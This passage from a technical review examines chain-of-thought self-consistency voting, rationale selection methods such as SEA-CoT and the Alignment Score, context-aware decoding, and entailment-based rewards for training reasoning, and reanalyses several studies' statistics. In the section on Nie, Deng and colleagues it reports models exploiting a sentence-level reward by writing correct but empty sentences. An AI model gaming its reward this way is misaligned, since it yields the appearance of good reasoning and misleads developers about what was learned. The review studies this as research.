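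Real questions also differ in difficulty, which makes errors correlated across a benchmark. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, again with one tempting wrong answer per question. Its average accuracy is still 60%. But if one sample is wrong, the question is probably a hard one, so the chance that the next sample is wrong rises from 40% to 62.5%. A majority vote over five samples raises accuracy on the easy half to 99.1% and lowers it on the hard half to 16.3%. Average accuracy falls to 57.7%, whereas it would rise to 68.3% if errors were independent.

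Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single sample, voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. Bahuguna also tried voting only when a few initial samples disagreed. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of voting on every question, so early agreement did not identify the questions on which voting would hurt.

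*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated independent votes to estimate how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a fixed preference on each question. The data are GPT-4.1 answers, in batches of 50 per question, that Ding (2026) published with *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* When the simulation gave every question the same average accuracy and spread the wrong votes evenly, a wrong answer won at most 0.6% of the time in three of four GPQA comparisons, compared with 42–60% in the real data. When each question had its own accuracy and its own common wrong answers, estimated from other batches, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the measured agreement among samples in cases where a wrong answer won.

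This second simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement for five open models on both GPQA and AIME, but only 59–78% of it for GPT-4.1 on AIME. Part of the remainder may come from differences between batches, since 53 people collected Ding's samples and the files do not record settings such as temperature. Letting preferences vary between batches more than accounted for the remainder.

Training a model to reason at length does not remove these preferences. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which kept the parameters the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the probability that two wrong answers matched rose from 0.379 to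 0.509.

Voting helps less on a hard question when the wrong answers coincide, but reasoning also left fewer hard questions. The share of questions on which fewer than half of eight samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Across eight models, voting on MATH-500 removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, with or without reasoning.

### One answer, many rationales

Voting selects an answer without changing any rationale or determining which one to show the user. In the ticket question, the linked, repetitive and bare rationales would each add one vote for $26. So would a rationale with two errors that cancel out, such as 3 × 8 = 25 followed by 50 − 25 = 26.

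Wang, Wei and colleagues asked PaLM-540B whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. Two samples correctly answered no, and both counted equally in the vote. One simply stated that Albany, New York, is the largest. The other compared populations of 88,000 and 95,000, figures that the researchers note are not exactly right.

Rationales for the same answer can contradict each other. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) describe three model outputs that all correctly recommend atropine for a patient with symptoms from a slow heartbeat. One attributes the drug's effect to stimulating β₁-adrenergic receptors, another to blocking M₂ muscarinic receptors, and the third to inhibiting the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. Atropine blocks muscarinic receptors, so the first and third explanations are false. A unanimous vote would hide this, and a user shown one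 rationale at random would probably read a false one.

The frequency of such conflicts is less clear. Wang and Yang sampled three independent rationales per question from Qwen 2.5 72B and compared those that reached the same answer. They matched each step with the closest step in another rationale and used a classifier to detect contradictions. It flagged 10.8% of the matches on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and 16.1% on MedThink-Bench. But their formula counts a step as contradictory only if the classifier flags it against every step of the other rationale. A real disagreement would normally concern only one or two of those steps, so these rates could include many classifier errors and miss many conflicts.

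Rationales can differ without conflicting. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) extracted the steps from 12 rationales per question. They found that rationales from a single model had 36.9% of their steps in common, compared with 28.5% for rationales from four models. Much of what a user reads therefore depends on which rationale the developer picks.

When every sample gives the same answer, support among the rationales is only a weak sign that the answer is right. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this using cases where eight samples from Qwen3-8B all agreed. This happened on 59% of MedQA questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers scored how far the conclusions of the eight rationales supported one another. In pairs of one right and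 one wrong unanimous answer from MedQA, the right answer had the higher score 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Voting also makes the answer depend less on any one rationale. In the example with five samples that are each right 60% of the time, switching one sample's answer changes the result only if the other four are split two against two, which happens 35% of the time. With 21 samples, one switch changes the result 12% of the time. The rationale a developer displays usually could have reached another answer without changing the outcome, whether it was picked at random from the winning side or by ranking the candidates, for instance with an entailment test.

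### Does more sampling make rationales more faithful?

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on 100 GSM8K problems, with N set to 1, 5 and 20 sampled rationales per problem. As a proxy for faithfulness, Mehta used early answering, but only the starting condition from Lanham and colleagues' test, in which the model has no rationale. To get this early answer, Mehta gave the model the problem at temperature zero and asked for only the final number. Each sampled rationale scored 1 if its answer differed from the early answer and 0 if the two matched, so a score of 0.54 means that 54% of the rationales ended in a different answer.

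| Model | Accuracy, N = 1 | Accuracy, N = 5 | Accuracy, N = 20 | Score, N = 1 | Score, N = 5 | Score, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

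GPT-5.2 became more accurate, and its score hardly changed. Claude's score more than tripled at N = 5, while its accuracy fell slightly. Mehta suggests that Claude "overthinks" by second-guessing good first intuitions when it has to write several rationales.

This explanation does not fit the procedure. The samples are separate outputs from the same prompt, and the model has no access to the other four when it writes one of them. Each rationale therefore comes from the same distribution whatever N is. The early answer does not depend on N either. For any question,

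expected score per rationale = 1 − probability that a sampled rationale ends in the early answer

N does not appear on the right-hand side, and averaging over more rationales only makes the estimate more precise. The scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-flash match this prediction.

Claude's score rose by 0.62, which is too much to be explained by chance, since the standard error at N = 1 is about 0.04 with 100 problems. The rise would still be unexplained if Mehta had in fact scored only the winning answers. Voting favours the more common answer on each question, but if 73% of single rationales match the early answer, a vote of five can raise the expected score from 0.27 to at most about 0.32. Either the measurement failed or something changed between the runs, so the result does not show that voting makes reasoning more faithful.

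A fault in the early answers would fit the pattern best. If requests failed or the script could not read the replies, the early answers would be blank. A blank would differ from every rationale's answer, so each rationale would score 1. Accuracy would stay about the same, because it does not depend on the early answers. Some of DeepSeek's early answers also probably changed between runs, even though the temperature was zero. Its rationales nearly always reached the right answer, so its score, which rose from 0.440 to 0.541, is close to the share of early answers that were wrong.

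The script may also have misread some rationales' answers. It looked for a boxed answer, then for "the answer is", then for an equals sign followed by a number at the end of a line, and otherwise took the last number in the text. Mehta capped each output at 1,024 tokens. If the cap cut a rationale off before its conclusion, the script could take an intermediate result, such as the 24 in the ticket question, as the final answer. That would lower accuracy and often raise the faithfulness score, since the wrong number would probably differ from the early answer.

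The low baselines make this more plausible. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with one sample, while Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, scored 89% on GSM8K in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026). In one of Mehta's examples, the question is how much someone earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. The five extracted answers were 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, so the vote gave 12 instead of the correct 10. Mehta attributes the error to rounding, but 12 is also the hourly rate in the question, and a script that extracted the wrong number would produce the same votes.

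Several of the statistics are inconsistent too:

- Claude's accuracy of 74.3% is impossible with 100 problems, and no number of problems from 75 to 100 gives it either. Mehta's own breakdown has 78 problems right at N = 1, of which voting lost 18 while gaining 14 others, which makes 74%.
- The 95% confidence interval for Claude's score at N = 1 runs from 0.23 to 0.31. One hundred yes-or-no scores averaging 0.27 should give an interval about twice as wide, roughly 0.18 to 0.36. The accuracy intervals, from the same 100 problems, do have about the expected width.
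- The stated total of 26 requests per problem and model is exactly 1 + 5 + 20. That covers the rationales and leaves nothing for the early answers. It also implies that each value of N had its own batch of rationales, so the batches could have differed for reasons unrelated to voting.

GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy is more believable, because voting can raise accuracy, but the evidence for the gain is weak. The 12-point gain at N = 5 had a p-value of 0.031 in a study that made eight such comparisons, and the 8-point gain at N = 20 was not statistically significant.

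### Making the answer follow the rationale

Voting changes which answer is selected without affecting how the model uses each rationale. Context-aware decoding instead takes a rationale as given and changes how strongly the model relies on it when choosing the tokens of the answer. Researchers developed the method to make models follow a supplied document instead of their memorised knowledge, and Yamaguchi applied it to the model's own rationales in October 2026.

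The model first writes a rationale in the normal way. For each token of the answer, it then computes two sets of probabilities, one given the question and the rationale and the other given only the question. The method combines them:

adjusted probability ∝ P(token | question, rationale) × [P(token | question, rationale) ÷ P(token | question)]^α

Both probabilities also depend on any answer tokens already written. The ratio in brackets is above 1 for tokens that the rationale made more likely, and α sets how much weight the ratio gets. At α = 0 the formula gives ordinary decoding. Yamaguchi used α = 1 after trying values from 0.1 to 5 on training questions.

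Suppose the ticket rationale correctly concludes $26, but the question alone pulls the model towards $24. With made-up probabilities:

| Answer | Given question only | Given question and rationale | Adjusted weight (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50² ÷ 0.80 = 0.31 |
| $26 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45² ÷ 0.10 = 2.03 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would output $24 despite the rationale, but the adjusted version outputs $26. If the rationale had wrongly concluded $25, the same calculation would have favoured $25.

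Yamaguchi replaced the rationales on GSM8K to test whether the model's answers depended more on them under the new method. When Qwen3-8B received a rationale from a different question, its accuracy was 43.4% with ordinary decoding and 27.8% with the new method. When it received the reference solution, its accuracy was 94.9% with ordinary decoding and 95.8% with the new method. The new method therefore made answers follow the supplied text more closely, whether that text was irrelevant or correct. Some of the drop with irrelevant rationales may come from the model declining to answer, since in one example it replied that the rationale had nothing to do with the question.

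With the model's own rationales, which were identical under both kinds of decoding, accuracy rose on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No rationale | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.1% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| MATH | 1.7% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.3% | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| AQuA | 58.9% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.3% | 50.2% | 52.3% |

The large gain on MATH may come partly from fixing problems other than the mathematics, such as the format of the answers. The baseline scored 17.2%, while Althoubi's results put the same model above 84% on MATH-500, a subset of that benchmark, even with its reasoning mode off. This gap suggests that most of the baseline's answers failed because of such problems. The other gains are between 0.7 and 2.1 points.

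An annotator checked the 1,319 GSM8K rationales and judged 1,201 correct. Of these, 33 had led to a wrong answer under ordinary decoding. The new method corrected ten of those answers and made no right answer wrong. For the 118 incorrect rationales, it changed no answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The gain on GSM8K therefore came from the rare cases where the model had failed to follow a correct rationale. The method did not help with incorrect rationales, which were more common.

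Context-aware decoding can also be combined with voting. Voting over three samples scored 89.6% with ordinary decoding and 90.8% with context-aware decoding. Context-aware decoding added 1.5% to the running time for a single rationale, while voting over three samples tripled it.

Yamaguchi cautions that stronger dependence on a rationale is not the same as faithfulness. Subtracting the question-only prediction does not remove influences on the rationale itself. If a user's wrong suggestion has already led the model to generate a rationale supporting it, this method would only make the answer depend more on that rationale.

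## Selecting the rationale that best fits an entailment test

Voting over sampled rationales picks an answer but doesn't determine which rationale to show the user. In *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) proposed ranking the rationales that led to the winning answer by how well each one fits the question and that answer. Their method, Self-Entailment-Alignment chain of thought (SEA-CoT), measures fit partly by counting shared words and partly by entailment, in which the truth of one text guarantees or strongly supports the truth of another.

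SEA-CoT selects rationales without training the model. It changes only which rationale is displayed. The model's parameters, the rationales it tends to write and the winning answer are the same as under ordinary voting.

### How SEA-CoT scores a rationale

The method has five steps:

1. Sample ten rationales, each ending in an answer.
2. Keep the rationales that reach the most common answer.
3. In a separate prompt, ask the same model whether entailment holds between a rationale and the question plus answer. The model's probability of "yes" is the entailment score, S_e.
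4. Remove common words such as "the" from both texts and compute the overlap score, S_o.
5. Show the rationale with the highest total, S = S_e + S_o.

The overlap score is

S_o = key words that appear in both texts ÷ key words that appear in either text

Both scores run from 0 to 1 and count equally.

The SEA-CoT prompt mixes two directions of entailment. It tells the model to "predict if the hypothesis entails the premise", but its worked examples test whether the premise entails the hypothesis. In one, the premise describes a man playing an electric guitar on stage, the hypothesis describes a man playing guitar on stage, and the answer is yes. The hypothesis does not entail the premise, because the guitar might not be electric. If the question plus answer is the premise and the rationale is the hypothesis, as the order in the paper's formula suggests, a model that follows the instruction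 checks whether the rationale entails the question plus answer, while one that follows the examples checks the reverse.

Checking the argument would mean testing whether the question's facts and the rationale's steps together entail the answer. If the rationale must instead entail the question and answer, it has to repeat the question's facts. If the question and answer must entail the rationale, any useful outside fact counts against it, such as the fact that plants need sunlight for photosynthesis. A rationale that only restates the question and answer passes both tests.

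The model may also judge entailment poorly. In *LLMSR@XLLM25*, Li, Wan and Sui (2025) had an untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model split rationales for logic questions into statements and evidence, then judge whether the evidence entailed each statement. The model scored 75.3 out of 100 for listing the conditions in the question, 20.2 for matching statements with evidence, and 11.6 when the entailment judgements were also counted. Much of the drop in score came before the judging step, but Li and colleagues also report that the model mishandled negation and invented evidence. SEA-CoT used a larger but older Llama model.

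### A restatement can beat a calculation

Suppose the ticket question plus its answer has ten key words: ticket, cost, 8, Ana, buy, 3, pay, 50, change and 26. One rationale is the bare calculation, with the key words 3, 8, 24, 50 and 26. Another restates the question and answer using all ten key words, with no working. With invented entailment scores that strongly favour the calculation:

| Rationale | Shared key words | Key words in either text | S_o | S_e (invented) | S |
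|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 4 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| Restatement | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

SEA-CoT would select the restatement unless the calculation's entailment score were more than 0.64 higher. The number 24 lowers the calculation's score because it appears in neither the question nor the answer, even though it is the result that links the two steps. Repeating the multiplication three times would not lower the score further, since S_o counts each word once.

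Arithmetic is a hard case for this method. Yeo and colleagues tested the method on commonsense questions, where a good rationale often reuses the question's words. In their example about someone's Amish cousins, SEA-CoT picked a rationale with the word "shunned", while rationales from other methods used "would not wear", which had a weaker connection to the question and led a second model to the wrong answer.

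### How the researchers tested it

Yeo and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 2 70B on OpenBookQA, QASC and StrategyQA. QASC questions have eight options and require combining several facts, while StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no and depend on unstated intermediate facts. The researchers compared SEA-CoT with generating a single rationale, voting on the answer and showing the most probable rationale for the winner, question decomposition, and Self-Refine, in which the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own rationale.

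Two of their tests adapt Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing and added-mistake tests, using GPT-3.5 to make the edits. An automatic check kept only paraphrases that should preserve the answer and mistakes that should change it. This filtering may explain why paraphrases changed only 1–6% of StrategyQA answers, while mistakes changed over 60%.

The counterfactual overlap test checks whether a rationale mentions a change in the question. GPT-4 edits the question so that a different option becomes correct. For example, the answer to "Which of these things will supplement a squirrel's caloric needs?" is "nuts", and replacing the squirrel with a bear changes it to "fish". If the model answers both versions correctly but its rationale for the new version shares no word with the edit, the test counts the rationale as unfaithful. This is a crude proxy for disclosure. "Large animals can live on fish"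 would fail because it lacks the word "bear". The test would also pass "A bear needs calories, so the answer is fish", even though it explains nothing.

SEA-CoT has an advantage on this test because S_o is higher for rationales that use the question's words, including the edited ones. Selection and evaluation therefore partly share a criterion, which accounts for part of any improvement.

The remaining test measures simulatability, which is how much a rationale helps another model or a person predict the first model's answer. Yeo and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter "student" model to answer the questions with and without the rationales. A rationale that simply states the answer would make this easy, so they used leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which Hase and colleagues introduced in 2020. It divides the questions into a leaking group, where the student gets the answer right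 from the rationale alone, and a non-leaking group, where it does not. Then

LAS = ½ × (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

Each gain is the student's accuracy with the question and rationale minus its accuracy with the question alone. If 80 of 100 rationales leak the answer and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5, the average gain is 27 points, but LAS is 15 because it weights the two groups equally. This weighting limits the benefit of leaking an answer but doesn't eliminate it. The student is also scored against the correct answer, whether or not Llama 2 gave it, so LAS reflects how useful a rationale is for the task more than how well it predicts Llama 2's answer.

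### Results

SEA-CoT had the best average score on all three datasets. On OpenBookQA it beat most other methods by over 75%, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled every measure to between 0 and 1 before averaging.

A comparison on StrategyQA is more informative because it holds the sampling method fixed and changes only the rule for choosing among rationales with the majority answer. The last two rows use the full SEA-CoT score with more samples.

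| Rule for choosing the rationale | Answers changed by paraphrase (%) | Counterfactual unfaithfulness (%) | Answers changed by a mistake (%) | Simulatability (LAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.1 | 6.44 | 62.17 | 11.87 |
| Most probable | 1.8 | 6.6 | 61.8 | 12.59 |
| Overlap only | 1.56 | 5.04 | 70.83 | 14.88 |
| Entailment only | 2.38 | 5.46 | 69.99 | 13.46 |
| Both (SEA-CoT), N = 10 | 1.2 | 3.81 | 61.24 | 16.97 |
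| Both (SEA-CoT), N = 30 | 2.01 | 5.98 | 67.77 | 17.2 |
| Both (SEA-CoT), N = 50 | 1.8 | 6.49 | 68.40 | 18.7 |

Selecting rationales by the full score with ten samples, rather than picking the most probable rationale, cut counterfactual unfaithfulness from 6.6% to 3.81% and raised simulatability from 12.59 to 16.97. Counting words did slightly better than judging entailment on all four measures, so the simpler component may account for much of the benefit.

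With the full score, inserted mistakes changed the answer 61.24% of the time, about as often as with a random choice, although either component alone gave about 70%. Yeo and colleagues suggest that SEA-CoT does poorly on this test because it is more accurate, and an accurate model changes its answer less readily. That may help to explain the gap between SEA-CoT and Self-Refine, but it can't explain the difference within the table, because every rule with ten samples returns the majority answer and so should have the same accuracy.

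Counterfactual unfaithfulness rose to 5.98% with 30 samples and 6.49% with 50, almost the level of the most probable rationale. If a higher score meant a more faithful rationale, taking more samples should have reduced unfaithfulness, since a larger pool usually contains a higher-scoring candidate. The researchers suggest that optimising several qualities at once becomes harder with more candidates. Chance is another possible explanation, because the table has no margins of error and the SEA-CoT run with ten samples differs noticeably from the larger runs on both unfaithfulness and mistakes. Simulatability is the only measure that consistently supports the method, as it rose with each increase in samples.

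The researchers also claim that a 7-billion-parameter model with SEA-CoT gives more interpretable rationales than the 70-billion-parameter model with other methods. On StrategyQA, the smaller model did score better on simulatability (15.97) and sensitivity to mistakes (70.62%), but its counterfactual unfaithfulness (7.81%) was worse than that of rationales chosen at random from the larger model's output.

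Even with a better way to score rationales, SEA-CoT could only choose among those the model wrote. If a user's wrong suggestion has influenced all ten rationales, the method will show the one that best justifies the wrong answer.

### Comparing the steps with a reference chain

SEA-CoT treats a rationale as a single block of text. *Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the relations between a rationale's steps. It introduces the Alignment Score, which compares these relations with those in a reference rationale, and a selection method called Semantic Consistency Optimization Sampling (SCOS). The final version, *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), changes the formula for the Alignment Score and replaces SCOS with other selection rules.

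To compute the score, a classifier first takes each pair of steps and gives the probabilities that one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The uncertainty of that judgement is its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the three probabilities

H is 0 if the classifier is certain and about 1.58 if all three relations are equally likely. Dividing each entropy by the total for its rationale gives a list p for the model's rationale and a list r for the reference. The 2026 formula compares them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

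D = ½ KL(r ‖ m) + ½ KL(p ‖ m), where m = (r + p) ÷ 2

Alignment Score = 100 × (1 − D)

KL(a ‖ b) is the sum of a × log(a ÷ b) over the entries in the lists. Suppose the three pairs in a reference have entropies of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and those in the model's rationale have 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The lists are then (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). With base-2 logarithms, D is about 0.06 and the score is about 94.

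The formula loses the distinction between entailment and contradiction, which matters for judging reasoning. A pair with a 90% predicted probability of entailment has the same entropy as a pair with a 90% predicted probability of contradiction, if the remaining 10% is split the same way. A rationale whose steps contradict each other could therefore match a sound reference perfectly.

The reference can be about a different question. The researchers put it in the prompt as a worked example and tell the model to answer a new question in the same style and with the same number of steps. In their illustration, the reference is about lightning and thunder, and the model explains why ice floats. The 2025 paper describes the references as human-written. In the 2026 version, a language model such as GPT-4o wrote them, another model ranked them, and people checked 5%.

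Both versions report that alignment peaks when a rationale has two steps before its conclusion. But a rationale with one step and a conclusion has only one pair, so dividing that pair's entropy by the total always gives 1, and the formula should give every such rationale a score of 100. The reported averages for one-step rationales were 46–58 in 2025 and 75–82 in 2026, so they must come from another calculation. The drop after two steps also differs greatly between the versions. GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell from 74.36 to 31.36 at three steps in the 2025 version, and from 81.00 to 78.50 in the 2026 version, which also used a different set of questions.

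### Selecting by error type

Wang and colleagues defined four errors in 2025 to explain low scores:

- Logical disconnection: the last step contradicts the conclusion.
- Thematic shift: two neighbouring steps have little similarity in meaning.
- Redundant reasoning: a step exactly repeats the one before it.
- Causal reversal: the conclusion entails the last step.

They fitted a weighted sum of the error rates to the shortfall from a perfect score:

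1 − score ÷ 100 = 0.23 × disconnection + 0.76 × shift + 1.50 × redundancy + 0.11 × reversal

They report that this explains 87% of the variance, and conclude that redundancy does the most harm. Applying the weights to the published error rates for five models at three lengths reproduces the 87% only if the baseline is a prediction of no shortfall. Against the usual baseline, the average shortfall, the weights explain about 4%, so they are poor evidence about which errors matter. For GPT-Neo-2.7B at three steps, for example, they predict a score of about 67, but the actual score was 23.91.

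SCOS samples several rationales and picks the one with the least thematic shift or the least repetition. It does not select against disconnection or reversal. These are the Alignment Scores for three-step rationales:

| Model | Single rationale | Self-consistency | SCOS, least repetition | SCOS, least thematic shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 23.91 | 32.38 | 39.43 | 33.55 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.49 | 30.06 | 36.39 | 33.44 |
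| LLaMA-13B | 25.71 | 32.07 | 36.13 | 36.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 31.36 | 32.67 | 33.50 | 35.02 |
| GPT-4 | 28.93 | 27.36 | 30.30 | 32.78 |

SCOS improved on a single rationale by an average of 29.84%, compared with about 15% for self-consistency alone. Removing repetition can't account for all of the improvement. LLaMA-13B had a redundancy rate of 0.00% at three steps, but choosing its least repetitive rationale still raised its score by 40%. The comparison also omits accuracy.

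The 2026 version does report accuracy, for eight models on science questions with three-step rationales. It tests choosing the rationale with the fewest errors, choosing the one with the highest Alignment Score, and a method called SC-Align, which takes a vote and then picks the highest-scoring rationale on the winning side. The changes below are relative to self-consistency:

| Selection rule | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in Alignment Score |
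|---|---|---|
| Least thematic shift | −0.41 | −0.34 |
| Least redundancy | −0.88 | +0.67 |
| Highest Alignment Score | +0.57 | +7.99 |
| Vote, then highest Alignment Score (SC-Align) | +0.38 | +7.66 |

Selecting against errors, as SCOS did, no longer changed the score much. The large gains in the last two rows are expected because those rules select for the quantity in the final column. SC-Align returns the majority answer, as self-consistency does, so their accuracy should differ only because of ties and differences between samples. Wang and colleagues take the small gains in accuracy as evidence that alignment and correctness go together, but if ties and differences between samples can produce a gain of 0.38 points, a gain of 0.57 is weak evidence. On three newer models, including GPT-5, choosing the highest-scoring rationale changed accuracy by an average of 0.03 points.

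There is better evidence that the score picks more readable text. Language models rated SC-Align's rationales more readable than self-consistency's in 45.5% of comparisons and less readable in 22.5%, with ties in the rest. The result held across three judge models and three entailment classifiers. These comparisons are evidence about plausibility. The researchers did not run perturbation tests, which could have given evidence about faithfulness.

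### Training models on entailment

Selection can't improve on the best rationale in the sample. In 2025 and 2026, several groups made entailment part of the reward in reinforcement learning to train models to write better-supported steps. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes FSPO, a method in which a language model checks whether supplied evidence entails each sentence of a rationale. The reward combines these checks with the correctness of the answer. *Genesis* (2026) extends step-level rewards to questions about images, scoring whether each step follows from earlier steps and the visual evidence, and whether it matches a reference rationale.

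In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions about a passage and used a classifier to check each sentence of the rationale against it. When the answer was right, a supported sentence earned 1 and an unsupported one −1. The models learned to exploit this reward by writing sentences that were correct but added nothing. The researchers therefore penalised sentences that kept returning to the same earlier point, along with repeated phrases. They also cut each rationale at its first unsupported sentence and had the model continue again from there, so that they could directly compare the bad continuation with a new one during training.

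They call supported sentences "faithful", but this is groundedness in the passage and not a measure of what produced the answer. The results below are averages over five datasets for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | Answers supported by the passage (%) | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| Reward for answers only | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5 | 54.2 |
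| Full method | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Full method without second continuations | 67.2 | 54.3 |
| Full method without the penalty for returning to a point | 77.9 | 61.1 |

The second continuations mattered most for support. Without them, rewarding individual sentences barely changed the share of supported answers. On one dataset, the full method also cut the share of unsupported sentences in rationales with correct answers from 21.0% to 7.5%, as measured with a different model from the one used to assign rewards.

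Some of the unsupported sentences seem to reflect real misunderstandings. Nie and colleagues took rationales that reached the right answer despite an unsupported sentence, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the subject of that sentence. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an unsupported answer to 59.5% of these questions. That rate is probably inflated, because the researchers generated five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors.

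For logic puzzles, software can check entailment exactly. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each step both in words and as a formal statement, which a logic solver then checked. A step is valid if the puzzle's premises and rules entail it. It is also novel if it neither restates a premise nor follows from the earlier steps. In the ticket question, "the tickets cost $24" would be novel only the first time, and "tickets cost $8 each" would never be novel. This method would therefore give little reward to the restatement that SEA-CoT selects.

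When the solver finds that the model's translation of the premises is consistent and gives a unique solution, the reward is

R = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × (0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction)

The base reward covers format, readability by the solver and, mostly, accuracy. Consistency means that the steps are compatible with the final solution.

With this reward, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 73.7% of ZebraLogic puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to assign attributes to people or houses. With answer-only rewards, it solved 66–67%. Without the novelty term, it solved 61.4%, and its successful rationales averaged 35.2 steps, compared with 22.4 under the full reward. The shorter rationales are unlikely to result from solving only easier puzzles, since the model solved more puzzles with the full reward.

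Rewarding novelty discourages repetition but does not require steps to build on one another. If the model went straight from the ticket question to "Ana gets $26", that step would count as valid and novel, because the premises entail it and no earlier step does. But if earlier steps had established "A or B" and "not A", the step "B" would get no novelty reward because they already entail it, even though stating it makes a useful connection explicit. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) addresses the links between steps more directly by training models to construct proofs in which a machine can check each intermediate conclusion and what it depends on.

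Rewards for individual steps do not always work. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many designs on three model sizes and two datasets, with rewards based on language-model judges, matching intermediate values and entropy measures. It reports that none gave a useful training signal, and that designs that looked plausible for linear algebra did not carry over to logical inference. Ali and colleagues' puzzles partly avoid this problem because a solver can determine exactly what each step adds, which it can't do for most questions in ordinary language.

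## Distillation and preference training: copying and ranking rationales

The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the "student" model to give a higher probability to every token in the "teacher" model's rationales. Training weights all tokens equally, including the word "therefore" and the number 24 in a ticket rationale, so the student also learns the teacher's habits, such as checking every sum twice. To pass on the reasoning without these habits, a developer has to filter the rationales, score them, or rank them against worse ones.

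### Scoring several qualities at once

MARIO is an early scoring method, which Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*. Their student was T5-Large, with only 0.7 billion parameters. They sampled five GPT-3 rationales for each training question and trained the student on those that reached the right answer. They then improved the student with four rewards:

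- Plausibility is a score from 0 to 1 from VERA, an 11-billion-parameter model that judges whether commonsense statements are true.
- Consistency is how much the rationale raises the probability of the correct answer, according to two small helper models, one with access to the rationale and one without.
- Diversity is a measure of repeated wording.
- Task correctness is 1 if the student's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

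The diversity reward counts sequences of two, three and four words:

diversity = (unique pairs ÷ all pairs) × (unique triples ÷ all triples) × (unique fours ÷ all fours)

"Three tickets cost $24. Three tickets cost $24." scores 4/7 × 4/6 × 4/5 ≈ 0.30. Replacing the second sentence with "The total for the tickets is $24" raises the score to 1, although that sentence still adds no information. The reward therefore discourages repeated phrases but not redundancy expressed in different words.

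A rationale can be rewarded for consistency just because it states the answer. Simulatability has the same weakness when it isn't adjusted for leakage. Ramnath and colleagues describe the consistency reward as faithfulness towards the correct answer, but it doesn't depend on the student's own answer.

The training loop extends an earlier algorithm called QUARK:

1. Sample new rationales and answers from the current student.
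2. Score each one on all four rewards.
3. Sort them into five bins for each quality reward and two for correctness, and attach a marker for each bin.
4. Add them to a pool that also contains the GPT-3 rationales, and train the student to produce each text from the question and its markers.
5. Repeat. At test time, supply the markers for the best bins.

Training maximises the log-probability of the text given the question and markers, minus a penalty for moving away from the original supervised model. Poor rationales stay in the pool, but the student learns to associate them with markers for low scores.

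### Keeping whatever reaches the right answer

Ramnath and colleagues compared MARIO with the supervised student and with a method that filters rationales for accuracy. The filtering method repeatedly samples rationales from the student, discards those with wrong answers and trains on the rest. For each dataset, the table shows whichever of MARIO's two versions had the better overall score. QuaRel asks about physical relationships, such as friction and smoothness, and NumerSense asks for missing numbers in commonsense statements.

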